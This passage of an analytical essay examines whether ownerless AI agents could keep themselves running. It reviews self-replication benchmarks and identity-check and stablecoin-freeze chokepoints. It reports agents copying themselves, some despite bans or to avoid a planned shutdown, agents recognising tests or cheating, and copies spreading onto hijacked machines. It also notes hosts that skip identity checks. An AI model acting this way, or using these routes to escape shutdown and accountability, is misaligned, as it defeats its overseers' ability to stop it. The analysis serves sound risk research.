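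OpenClaw makes this kind of continuity easy because it stores an agent's personality and operating rules in separate text files outside the model. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) used this separation to vary the personality, rules and model independently across thirteen agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent can likewise move to a new model without changing its personality file.

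An agent is easier to lose if its supplier stores its character. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models, which customers have adapted through extra training, when it shuts down the models they were built from. It was also due to end a feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers on 30 November 2026, and told developers to move them into their own code. An agent can avoid both problems by keeping its instructions and memory in files it controls. If it needs a model with special training, it can adapt an open-weight one and keep a copy.

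An agent that keeps its files but switches to a new model may behave differently. In November 2026, developers on OpenAI's forum were still discussing a request to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". Customers of a document converter probably wouldn't notice a new model as long as the conversions were correct, but readers of a newsletter with a distinctive voice might notice at once and cancel their subscriptions.

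Changing models matters most if the new model stops doing the tasks that kept the agent running. It might refuse to run a business that no person is responsible for, or follow the same instructions less carefully and fail to renew the server. The agent could then shut down with all its files intact and money still in its wallet. A trial during the notice period should therefore include routine jobs, such as paying a bill and restoring a backup, as well as the work that customers see. A sudden withdrawal leaves no time for a trial, so the agent would have to test substitutes beforehand and retest them whenever a supplier changed them.

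## What do replication tests show?

An agent that moves to a new host takes much the same steps as one that copies itself, except that the old copy stops. Since 2023, safety researchers have tested agents' ability to copy themselves because they worry about rogue replication, but their results also help show whether an agent could replace a lost server.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran an early replication test in 2023. According to a comparison of such tests in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the agents had to log in to Amazon's cloud, start a server, copy a small open-weight model onto it and get the model running. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents could do simple steps and sketch plausible plans for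 harder ones, but struggled with long sequences of actions.

Replication in these studies means getting a second copy running, usually on another machine. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, uses the word for models that reproduce by training offspring or by copying and mutating their own weights. Small models can do this. Hintze considers it infeasible for now for large models to teach their offspring, but an agent doesn't need to do that to outlive its server.

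### Why test the parts separately?

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) divides replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining machines, installing a copy on them and keeping access to them. This is partly for safety, because a complete test would mean letting an AI agent buy servers outside the laboratory, and the researchers might not be able to get every copy back.

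Testing each step separately also reveals more about weak models. If an agent can't open a hosting account, a test of the whole process ends there, and nobody learns whether the agent could have installed itself on the server. Small tasks are also easy to repeat, and AISI normally runs each one ten times per model.

Testing the parts of replication separately doesn't measure how often an agent would complete all of them. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of four parts, and the chances are independent, it completes all four only 13% of the time. An average can mislead even more, because an agent that always passes three parts and always fails the fourth averages 75% but never replicates.

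### Scores on simplified tasks

AISI reports results for 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, its replication benchmark. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The benchmark's tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that financial services require, but they are simplified and run in a controlled environment. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much money or time the agents had, or how closely the checks resembled real ones.

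The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and machines. They were weaker at installing copies on new machines, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The tested agents also struggled to keep access to a new machine. AISI notes that a real agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence undetected. Avoiding detection matters most for an escaped agent, since one that openly rents and pays for a server has no need to hide.

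Finding money looks easier in these tests than in the real-money trials, probably because a simplified task can leave out the search for customers.

The 2025 scores almost certainly understate what the models of late 2026 can do. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no newer replication scores, but AISI reported in mid-2026 that agents' measured ability changes when evaluators let them use more computing power. Palisade Research has gone further on installation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes copies that went on to copy themselves onto machines taken over without permission.

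### Told to copy itself

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested the whole copying process at once. They built agents from 32 models, told each agent to replicate itself on a new machine, and gave it ten attempts. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The best two, running on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven of ten attempts. An agent whose model had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

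The agents got no step-by-step instructions, so they had to work out which of their own files mattered, copy them, install the supporting software, and start the model and the agent program. Pan and colleagues had deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list, so the agents also had to notice what was missing. An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

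The researchers supplied nearly everything else. Each agent had its model's weights on disk and a working login for a service that allocated a free machine with a suitable processor. The service didn't check anyone's legal identity. The time limit was two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones.

Both "machines" were also containers, isolated sections of one physical server that behave like separate computers. The files therefore never crossed the internet. Qwen2.5-32B takes up about 66 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Uploading it at 10 megabits a second would take nearly 15 hours, although a connection between data centres would be much faster.

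Pan and colleagues at Fudan present their result as challenging OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose tests had found that stronger models could complete only a few of the key tasks. They suspect the companies didn't bring out their models' full ability. They may be right, but the tests also differed. OpenAI's included a bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's used Google's cloud, while the Fudan agents had a simple login service. But the companies' agents only had to install a small open-weight model, whereas the Fudan agents had to install themselves.

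*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares the Fudan study with AISI's original RepliBench study. It rates the first as weak evidence for autonomous replication and the second as weak evidence against it. Under the paper's rules, such a split makes the overall evidence "speculative".

The two studies conflict less than that label suggests. Fudan's agents could install themselves on a machine they were given, while RepliBench also tests whether agents can obtain one, so a model could easily pass the Fudan test and fail RepliBench. Uuk and colleagues themselves call the studies complementary. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so their rating doesn't cover newer models.

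SOCK, the benchmark by Raizada and colleagues, uses smaller tasks. An agent has to copy its program into a folder, start a new process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart, and copy itself into a neighbouring container. Eight models attempted all five tasks and passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65%.

These copies didn't include the models. The containers had about a gigabyte of disk space and a network allowance of about 10 megabytes, far too little for the weights of a large model. SOCK is therefore a reasonable test for an agent that rents its model and moves only its own small files.

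Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five SOCK tasks, while GPT-5 and three Claude models passed only two each. GPT-5 probably had the skill to do what Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so refusals or the test's setup may partly explain its result. SOCK's overall score also rewards speed, stealth and low use of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.58 out of 100 despite passing every task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.76 with two passes. An agent that needs to survive for years would benefit more from reliability than from speed.

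Raizada and colleagues leave out buying computing power because financial access and outside suppliers are too complex to simulate, though they acknowledge that the higher levels of persistence depend on it. SOCK also stops after one copy, so it doesn't test whether a copy could make another.

### Copying without being told

A model that can copy itself on request might never do so unprompted. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves unprompted by giving them a job in which copying would help but never mentioning it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues extended this work to 21 models and settings in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), running each test ten times.

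The agents ran as services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. In the first test, an agent had to keep its workload at a healthy level as requests came in, and the obvious solution was to start more copies of the service. The researchers supplied the machines, the operating manuals and permission to manage the system, so the agents needed no money, new accounts or proof of identity.

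Most agents made copies, but the number varied. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time with two extra copies per run. Qwen2.5-72B also solved it every time, but it averaged 6.6 copies and made more than the task required in all ten runs. Zhang and colleagues treat the surplus as a safety risk, and it would also be a financial risk for an agent that pays its own bills. At $10 a day per server, the 4.6 copies beyond Claude's two would cost $46 a day.

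Zhang and colleagues then told some agents they were not permitted to use the system's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied in two runs, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, still copied in nine. The paper's text describes the Claude models as fully obedient, but its results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in every run despite the ban.

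Adding a warning that failure would lead to shutdown raised o4-mini's count from two runs in ten to three. One extra run is too little evidence for Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that a threat to an agent's survival can make it less likely to follow rules.

The second test is closer to attrition. An automated process kept removing copies of the agent's service to free up resources, much as a billing system closes unpaid accounts. The agent was told to keep the service continuously available. Adding copies to the existing group helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The lasting solution was a separate group that the process wasn't shrinking.

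*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for all 21 models and settings. Eighteen made at least one copy, but only seven set up a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in seven of ten runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with five. Qwen2.5-72B made copies in eight runs but never left the shrinking group. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over its ten runs but succeeded in only two.

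An agent could make the same mistake with its hosting. If a host is about to close the agent's account, renting a second server from that account won't help. The agent has to recognise why it is losing servers before it can choose a useful replacement. The test, published in February 2026, used models from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models may well diagnose the problem more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues report the same experiment as Liu and colleagues, so the two publications aren't independent evidence. They also differ on which figures are for Qwen3-32B with reasoning and which are for the model without it. Zhang and colleagues' own risk scores fit Liu and colleagues' version, in which reasoning reduced the share of runs with surplus copies from 70% to 40%.

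Whether any of this copying was spontaneous depends on the definition. Nobody told the agents to copy themselves, but copying served their goal and they had permission to manage the system. A human engineer might have done the same. In December 2025, AISI wrote that there was no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. That is compatible with the Shanghai results if "spontaneously" means without a task that calls for copying. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself, though the agent had a long-term goal that the shutdown would have interrupted.

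Unattended software may keep running even if it copies itself only as a means to another goal. Someone who launches a self-supporting agent can tell it to replace lost servers, so the tests with direct instructions fit that case. An orphaned newsletter agent may have only an instruction to keep publishing, which is closer to the Shanghai tests. It could decide to move to a new host to carry out that instruction, without any wish to survive.

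The tests supplied or simulated different things:

| Test | Told to copy itself? | Money, machines and identity | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, RepliBench | Told to complete separate tasks | Simplified purchases and identity checks | Undisclosed | Best score rose from under 5% to over 60% on 11 tasks |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Free machine and working login, no identity check | 40 minutes or two hours | 11 of 32 agents succeeded at least once |
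| Raizada and colleagues | Told to copy files or keep programs running | Containers supplied, no purchases or identity check | Five separate tasks, with speed affecting the score | 26 of 40 combinations passed |
| Zhang and colleagues, changing workload | No | Machines and permissions supplied, no purchases or identity check | One task per run | Surplus copies in anything from none to all of a model's runs |
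| Liu and colleagues, repeated removal | No | Machines and permissions supplied, no purchases or identity check | One task per run | 7 of 21 ever found the lasting solution |

### What would this mean over several months?

The tests suggest that installation is unlikely to stop a capable agent from copying itself. Fairly small models could install copies of themselves by 2025, and an agent that rents its model has much less to copy. Bewick's bot Molty21, given a wallet, installed a copy of itself on a real rented server.

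Installation is only one part of replacing a server, however:

chance of replacing a server = chance of obtaining one × chance of installing on it × chance of keeping it

An agent must obtain a server, install itself there and keep the server. Its overall chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Fudan's test roughly measures the chance of installation. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of obtaining a server, a 95% chance of installing itself and a 90% chance of keeping the server. Its overall chance is about 68%. If most hosts turn it away and its chance of obtaining a server is only 10%, the overall chance falls below 9%, and better installation skills can hardly raise it.

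A short test also reveals little about whether an agent can keep its server, because no monthly invoice arrives during a two-hour trial and a certificate is unlikely to expire. Even Wu's assistant, with its 22 silent failures, would have looked healthy in most two-hour periods. A copy that answers a greeting has started correctly, but that is much easier than running for six months.

A failed test can be misleading too, because an agent with months available can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. An agent could practise on a cheap spare server long before it needed to move.

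Retrying, like restarting, doesn't help an agent that keeps making the same mistake, as Qwen2.5-72B did throughout the removal test. Some failures also prevent another attempt. For example, an agent that triggers a host's fraud filter may lose its account. Researchers usually reset the environment between attempts, but real suppliers don't.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent inside one of its test environments had identified the institute by name, despite precautions. In July it reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Those weren't replication tests, but in a replication test an agent could similarly inflate its score by finding a shortcut that real suppliers don't offer. Testers could also miss a model's tendency to copy itself without instructions if it behaved more cautiously when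 it suspected it was being watched.

Uuk and colleagues argue that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. That is a good reason not to release an agent with orders to spread, but it doesn't rule out a long trial of a harmless agent that has one job, a spending limit and a host willing to cancel its server without warning.

*OpenLife* (2026) comes closest to such a trial. The project deployed six agents, each designed to keep itself running on a budget. One of them, sami, appears to be the agent whose accounts showed $50 earned in 79 days. The researchers did not direct the agents' daily behaviour, but they created accounts for them, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. A trial without that help would test whether an agent could open its own accounts and recover from its own faults, abilities that the short copying tests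 mostly don't measure.

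## Where would identity checks still stop an agent?

Researchers opened the OpenLife agents' accounts. An agent without that help would have to sign up for each service itself, and some suppliers would ask for proof of identity.

In a KYC check, a business collects details such as a name, a date of birth and an address, and compares them with evidence, typically an official identity document and sometimes a live photo of the person holding it. The business then knows whom to bill or sue, and whom to name if the police ask about the account. It can also look the customer up on sanctions lists.

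Technical skill doesn't get an agent past an identity check, because the business wants to know who will answer for the account. An agent can fill in the form within seconds, but it has no passport or date of birth. Qu and colleagues point out that legal systems don't recognise AI software as a legal actor, and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, notes that know-your-customer rules assume a human account holder. It is therefore unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the account.

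A company is a legal person, so an agent might try to work through one. But a rule in force since 2018 generally requires US banks to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Even if nobody owns 25% of the company, it must still name somebody who runs it. If an agent made all the decisions, the company could not truthfully name anyone.

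FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, proposed changes to this rule on 17 November 2026 and is taking comments until 19 January. The changes would add to the rule a February 2026 exemption that spares banks from repeating the check every time an existing corporate customer opens another account. A company with a person behind it could then open more accounts for an agent more easily, but would still have to pass the first check.

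Every model failed the simplified identity check in the AI Security Institute's original *RepliBench* tests, and the institute concluded that agents would struggle to use the traditional financial system without "human enablers". The International AI Safety Report also found that models could not reliably pass identity checks. But *RepliBench* tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and the institute expected later ones to do much better. The institute has since reported higher combined scores, but these don't show how models did on the identity check alone.

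The models of late 2026 may now be able to pass identity checks. But an agent that passed under a false identity would have no real person behind its account. The account would be safe only until the business discovered the deception or asked for new proof of identity, and the deception would give the agent's suppliers a reason to shut it down.

### Which accounts need a person?

Suppose the owner of the document converter dies, and the agent that runs it needs new accounts. Many identity checks are avoidable. A check could end the business only at a chokepoint, a step that the agent cannot avoid and where another party can refuse or stop it.

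A bank is the supplier most certain to refuse an agent, because it identifies customers when they open an account, however small the balance. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from customer accounts, so the agent may not be able to use its late owner's account either. But an agent that earns and spends stablecoins can do without a bank.

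It can also do without a cryptocurrency exchange, as long as it never needs ordinary money. Exchanges are subject to anti-money-laundering rules much like those for banks, and *SoK* notes that the EU requires them to have a licence. The rules differ for cryptocurrency held in one's own wallet. In 2020 FinCEN proposed that banks and money services businesses verify identities for transfers above $10,000 involving such wallets, and keep records of those above $3,000. FinCEN dropped the plan on 5 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026). A small document converter would rarely have made transfers that large.

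In June 2026, US regulators proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to verify the identity of customers who deal with them directly, for example by redeeming tokens, but not of everyone who holds the tokens. The regulators considered it nearly impossible to identify every user worldwide, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

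The agent needs a server, and hosts have traditionally asked for little more than an email address and a payment card. The card partly serves as an identity check because a bank has already verified its holder. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The requirement would apply to both new and existing accounts, regardless of how much the customer spent. Blank Rome, a law firm, explains that providers would first have to determine whether each customer was foreign or American, then verify the foreign customers and the people who own foreign companies. American customers would therefore have to answer some questions too, and an agent with no owner would be hard to classify as either foreign or American.

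This proposal had still not become a final rule in May 2026, two years after the comment period closed, according to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in making the rule sound inevitable. It expects providers to get a year to comply, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would have little effect before the end of 2027. The proposal rests on two presidential orders. One, which added duties concerning AI training, is no longer in force, according to a White House notice from March 2026. The notice still lists the other, the 2021 order behind the identity checks, among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency.

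In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a newer rule on computing power for AI, to take effect on official publication. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a wider "know your customer" duty. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, while the agent would need eight to run a large open-weight model.

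The rule may still affect small customers, because the threshold applies to the combined use of all the restricted companies in a data centre. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that regulators expect foreign data centres to check whether any of their customers are restricted. A data centre might therefore ask even a small customer where it is based and who owns it. The rule does not apply to an ordinary web server without advanced chips.

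Model developers set their own requirements. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may require verification for certain models or features. A person must present a physical government-issued document, and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail keep the access they already have. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases". An organisation must give its registration number and have someone show a physical photo ID on its behalf. Neither company gives a spending threshold.

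If providers required verification for the models that replace retired ones, an unverified agent's existing access would last only until its current models were retired. It would then need a reseller or an open-weight model.

Freelance marketplaces also tend to ask workers for a name, since they have to pay them and may have to report the payments to tax authorities. Some platforms reject agents even when a known person is behind them. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, two weeks after its launch in September 2026. Daodu reports that Meta says users approve every purchase, but Amazon cannot confirm this itself. An agent with no owner would have an even weaker case for being admitted.

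Domain registrars are less of an obstacle. The holder's name on a domain record isn't necessarily verified, and Conway Cloud doesn't require a human account.

| Account | What triggers an identity check | Rule and status | Can the agent manage without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Opening an account, with checks on company owners from 25% and one controller | US rule in force since 2018, changes proposed in November 2026 | Yes, if it earns and spends cryptocurrency |
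| Exchange | Usually opening an account | Anti-money-laundering rules in force | Yes, until it needs ordinary money |
| Cloud host | The host's own policy, or a foreign customer's account under the US proposal | Proposed in January 2024, not final in May 2026 | No, but it can choose a host that doesn't ask |
| Model developer | Certain models, features or uses | Company policy | Yes, with a reseller or an open-weight model |
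| Freelance marketplace | The marketplace's own policy | Varies | Only if it finds customers elsewhere |
| Domain registrar | A named holder, not always verified | ICANN policy in force | Yes, but its customers may lose track of it |

### Tying an agent to a person

Several groups want to be able to check an agent much as a bank checks a customer. Proof, an identity verification company in Boston, has introduced a protocol called x401. According to Daodu, a website can use it to demand evidence that an agent works for a particular person whose identity Proof has verified with a government document and a biometric signature. x401 complements x402, which lets the agent pay but doesn't identify the person behind the agent to the seller.

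Other proposals cover more than identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) sets out five "Know Your Agent" checks, beginning with which legal person ultimately stands behind the agent. A firm would also need to know how much the agent may spend and how its authority can be revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each agent carry a credential listing what its owner has authorised. If the agent asked for anything else, the business would refuse or refer the request to the owner.

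These schemes are at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that the United States had no federal law on AI identity and that no technical standard covered every stage of delegating authority to an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on the subject. Companies increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in a different format.

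If the schemes spread, they would probably help agents that have owners and harm those that don't. Today, a website that can't tell the two apart has to admit both or block both. Once most legitimate agents carry credentials, the website can turn the rest away and lose little business. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an organisation that wouldn't accept unidentified human workers has the same reason to refuse unidentified agents. An orphaned agent might keep using its owner's credential until the credential expired or its issuer asked the owner to renew it.

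Lawmakers could instead give agents a legal identity of their own, so that an agent could pass an identity check honestly, though neither of the two ideas described here is law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a registered form called an "A-corp", which agents would need for economically significant actions. Businesses would have to verify the registration, although a lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance and healthcare. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal personality that would let courts sue or fine an agent and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Because people might use such agents to escape blame for harm, Qu and colleagues would also keep those who enable or profit from an agent liable.

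### Living on suppliers that don't ask

The main objection is that an agent can avoid identity checks by buying from sellers that don't require them, such as Conway Cloud, BlockRun and the two that supplied Bewick's bot Molty21. Qu and colleagues argue that control by large providers affects how common self-supporting agents become, not whether they can exist.

The objection is correct at present for servers and models. A funded agent can buy its next server without an identity check, as long as the sellers that don't require one stay in business. But an agent limited to these sellers gives up a lot, and its largest loss is probably customers. Without the freelance marketplaces, it would have to rely on its own website or on other agents, which buy very little. An agent earning the average income of a service in the x402 registry, excluding the one dominant seller, would need more than 20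 years to earn the median fee for a single project in the Remote Labor Index. Business clients may also want an invoice from a registered company.

The agent might also pay more. It couldn't use a cheaper host that required identification, and resellers may add a fee to the model developer's price. Sellers have little reason to give credit to customers they don't know, so the agent would normally pay in advance and need a larger reserve than a business that pays its bills a month later.

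Reliability is harder to judge because few of these sellers have a long record. Hosts that don't check identity probably attract spammers too, so email services may treat messages from their servers, including the document converter's receipts, as spam.

An agent could also get machines from decentralised computing networks, though these can have far fewer active devices than they advertise. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that io.net lists 327,000 devices, of which about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Several thousand machines would be plenty for one agent. Price is a bigger worry. On another network, Chutes, operators receive 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than customers pay, so prices could rise sharply if the rewards shrank.

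The number of sellers that don't check identities may also change. Suppose an agent knows of ten suitable hosts, and each year one in five closes or starts checking. With no new hosts, about one would remain after ten years. New ones would probably open, since they could make money from customers other hosts refuse. But a law requiring every host in a country to check identities could remove many of them at once, and the agent would have to look abroad.

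### Borrowing legal standing

A willing person can solve most of these problems by acting as a sponsor, who opens the accounts, passes the checks and accepts responsibility while the agent does the work. Andon Labs does this for its shop in San Francisco. With a sponsor, the document converter could join a marketplace, use a bank account and sign contracts.

The sponsor takes on the risk of being sued. Qu and colleagues mention a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. A document converter is much less dangerous, but it could leak a client's files. If a sponsor faced a 1% chance each year of a $50,000 claim, the expected cost would be $500 a year, or about $42 a month. An agent with a few regular customers could pay that. The sponsor would probably also want the power to stop the agent, and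 a cautious sponsor would insist on it.

Authorities could then reach the agent through the sponsor. A court can order the sponsor to hand over records or close the accounts, and a tax office can send the sponsor a bill. Hu and Fangting observe that logging, oversight and liability all depend on there being somebody who can be found. A sponsor can be found, so a sponsored agent is easier to stop than one that nobody answers for, even though it has better suppliers and more customers.

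The agent also depends on the sponsor's health and patience. If one sponsor in ten dies, loses interest or withdraws each year, the original sponsor has about a 12% chance of still being there after twenty years. The agent could look for a successor in advance, or the sponsor could set up a company whose directors replace one another. A company can outlive its founder, but someone must still be in charge of it and willing to show a passport when a supplier asks.

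Agents can already hire people for physical tasks through RentaHuman, a platform that Qu and colleagues describe. But paying someone to collect a parcel doesn't make that person responsible for the agent's business. A sponsor has to agree to a continuing role, and would want to know what the agent does and where it came from. An orphaned document converter with satisfied customers should be able to provide that information. An escaped agent would have more trouble finding a sponsor, because its former operator and the police would first look to question anyone who had knowingly sponsored it.

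## Where could its payments be frozen or refused?

Even if nobody ever asks the document converter's agent for a passport, its money still has to reach its suppliers. Suppose a customer owes it a dollar for a conversion, and the agent wants to spend that dollar on hosting. To take a card payment, it would need an account with a payment processor, and processors open those for people and companies. An agent without an owner would probably ask for a stablecoin instead. Several parties could still stop the dollar on its way:

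| Stage | Who could stop the dollar | How the agent might avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| The customer buys a stablecoin | The exchange, or the bank that funds the purchase | Serve customers who already hold stablecoins |
| The coin moves to the agent's address | The stablecoin's issuer or, rarely, the people who run the blockchain | Accept several coins |
| The coin sits in the agent's wallet | The issuer, and the wallet provider if it has to approve each payment | Keep its own key and spread its savings |
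| The agent pays for hosting | The host, or a company that handles the host's payments | Use another host |
| The agent changes the coin into ordinary money, if the host takes nothing else | The exchange and the bank | Use only suppliers that accept cryptocurrency |

The wallet provider is the easiest to remove, since an agent can generate and keep its own key. Payment companies are harder to avoid because the seller chooses them, as the loss of OpenRouter's automated crypto payments showed. The coin's issuer can block coins even when they are already in the agent's own wallet.

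### Why a valid signature isn't enough

A stablecoin is a smart contract that keeps a list of addresses and the number of coins at each. When the agent signs a payment, the blockchain checks the signature and then runs the contract, which makes further checks of its own. The payment goes through only if all of these hold:

valid signature + enough coins + no block on the address

The computers that maintain the blockchain enforce the signature rule, but a stablecoin's issuer decides which addresses to block. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and blockchain-based finance, describes the blacklists in the contracts for USDC and USDT, the two largest stablecoins. Once the issuer adds an address to its blacklist, that address can no longer send the coin.

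The agent's key still works after a freeze. The blockchain accepts the signature and runs the contract but records the payment as failed, and the agent may still owe a network fee. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) explains that other coins at the same address remain usable. An agent with frozen USDC could therefore still spend its ether, Ethereum's currency.

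A blacklisted address can still receive USDT, so the document converter could keep selling conversions for coins it can't spend. It might not detect the block until a hosting payment failed. Tether, which issues USDT, can also reduce a blacklisted address's balance to zero.

### Who gets frozen?

Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT, mostly in connection with fraud and theft, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). It froze more than 1.5 billion of that after the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, and says it acted within 30 minutes.

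Circle, which issues USDC, had frozen a total of roughly $109 million across about 372 addresses up to early 2026, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. After the Binance theft, Circle froze about $1.1 billion, around ten times that total, according to Zhang (2026) in *Circle Freezes $1.1B USDC After $6B Binance Exploit Attributed to North Korea*.

Tether has also frozen large sums because of sanctions. In January 2026 it blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). In April it froze more than $344 million at two addresses, which the US Treasury identified the next day as belonging to Iran's central bank.

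The two companies also differ in what they need before they act. Tether grants some police requests without a court order, while Circle freezes coins only when an authority legally compels it to, according to its *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026). Circle followed that policy in April, when hackers stole about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, and converted the money into USDC, which Circle didn't freeze. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that freezing users' money at a private company's discretion would create a "moral quandary" (Kubinec, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*, 2026).

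Most cases are much smaller. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes one in Walworth County, Wisconsin. In 2025, a man there put part of his savings into a fake investment platform after receiving text messages from a stranger. That August, a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC in the private wallet that held the money, and Circle did so immediately. Somebody first had to trace the coins to an address and persuade the court to order the freeze.

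Getting the money back was harder. In December a judge ordered Circle to cancel the frozen coins and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it had no technical way to do this, and prosecutors charged the company with a misdemeanour. Tether does cancel and reissue coins, and says it has returned about 1.2 billion USDT to victims and law enforcement.

Freezes can also hit businesses by mistake. Circle once blocked 16 business wallets, including one that served as a bridge between blockchains, because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. AMLBot believes that nobody had checked by hand what the addresses were. AMLBot sells such checks, so it has an interest in saying this, but Circle seems unlikely to have frozen a bridge holding other people's money on purpose.

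EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blacklisted, and that it destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025. Many of those addresses presumably belonged to thieves, so an innocent owner should have a better chance of getting funds released. An agent without an owner would still be in a weak position, because it can't go to court in its own name or show a claims department who the rightful owner is.

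### What the law will require

Stablecoin issuers built these blacklists before US law required them. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze coins. The Act and a rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, take effect on 18 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). Issuers will then generally need approval to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States.

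The OCC's rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption, and leaves sanctions and money laundering to other rules. FinCEN (2026) proposed rules on both in April. Issuers would have to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law, and would have to obey any lawful order. Both duties would cover coins that have passed to people who never dealt with the issuer, which is how an agent would normally get them. The proposal was not yet final on 22 October, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *US bank regulator OCC sets out stablecoin rules under the GENIUS Act* (2026).

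None of this would require Circle to search for agents without owners. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that regulators describe the duty to block transactions as applying mainly to economic sanctions. In other cases, an issuer would usually wait for an order, which under the Act must specify the coins or accounts it covers.

An agent might look for a stablecoin whose issuer can't freeze it. But from 18 July 2028, exchanges and similar firms may not deal in stablecoins that don't comply with the GENIUS Act, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Such a coin could still exist on its blockchain, but customers would have trouble buying it and the agent would have trouble selling it.

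From 10 July 2027, an anti-money-laundering regulation that the EU adopted in 2024 will bar banks and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide who paid whom. The ban doesn't cover a wallet whose key only the agent holds, because that isn't an account with a company. But the ban would affect the agent if it wanted a European exchange to turn its coins into euros.

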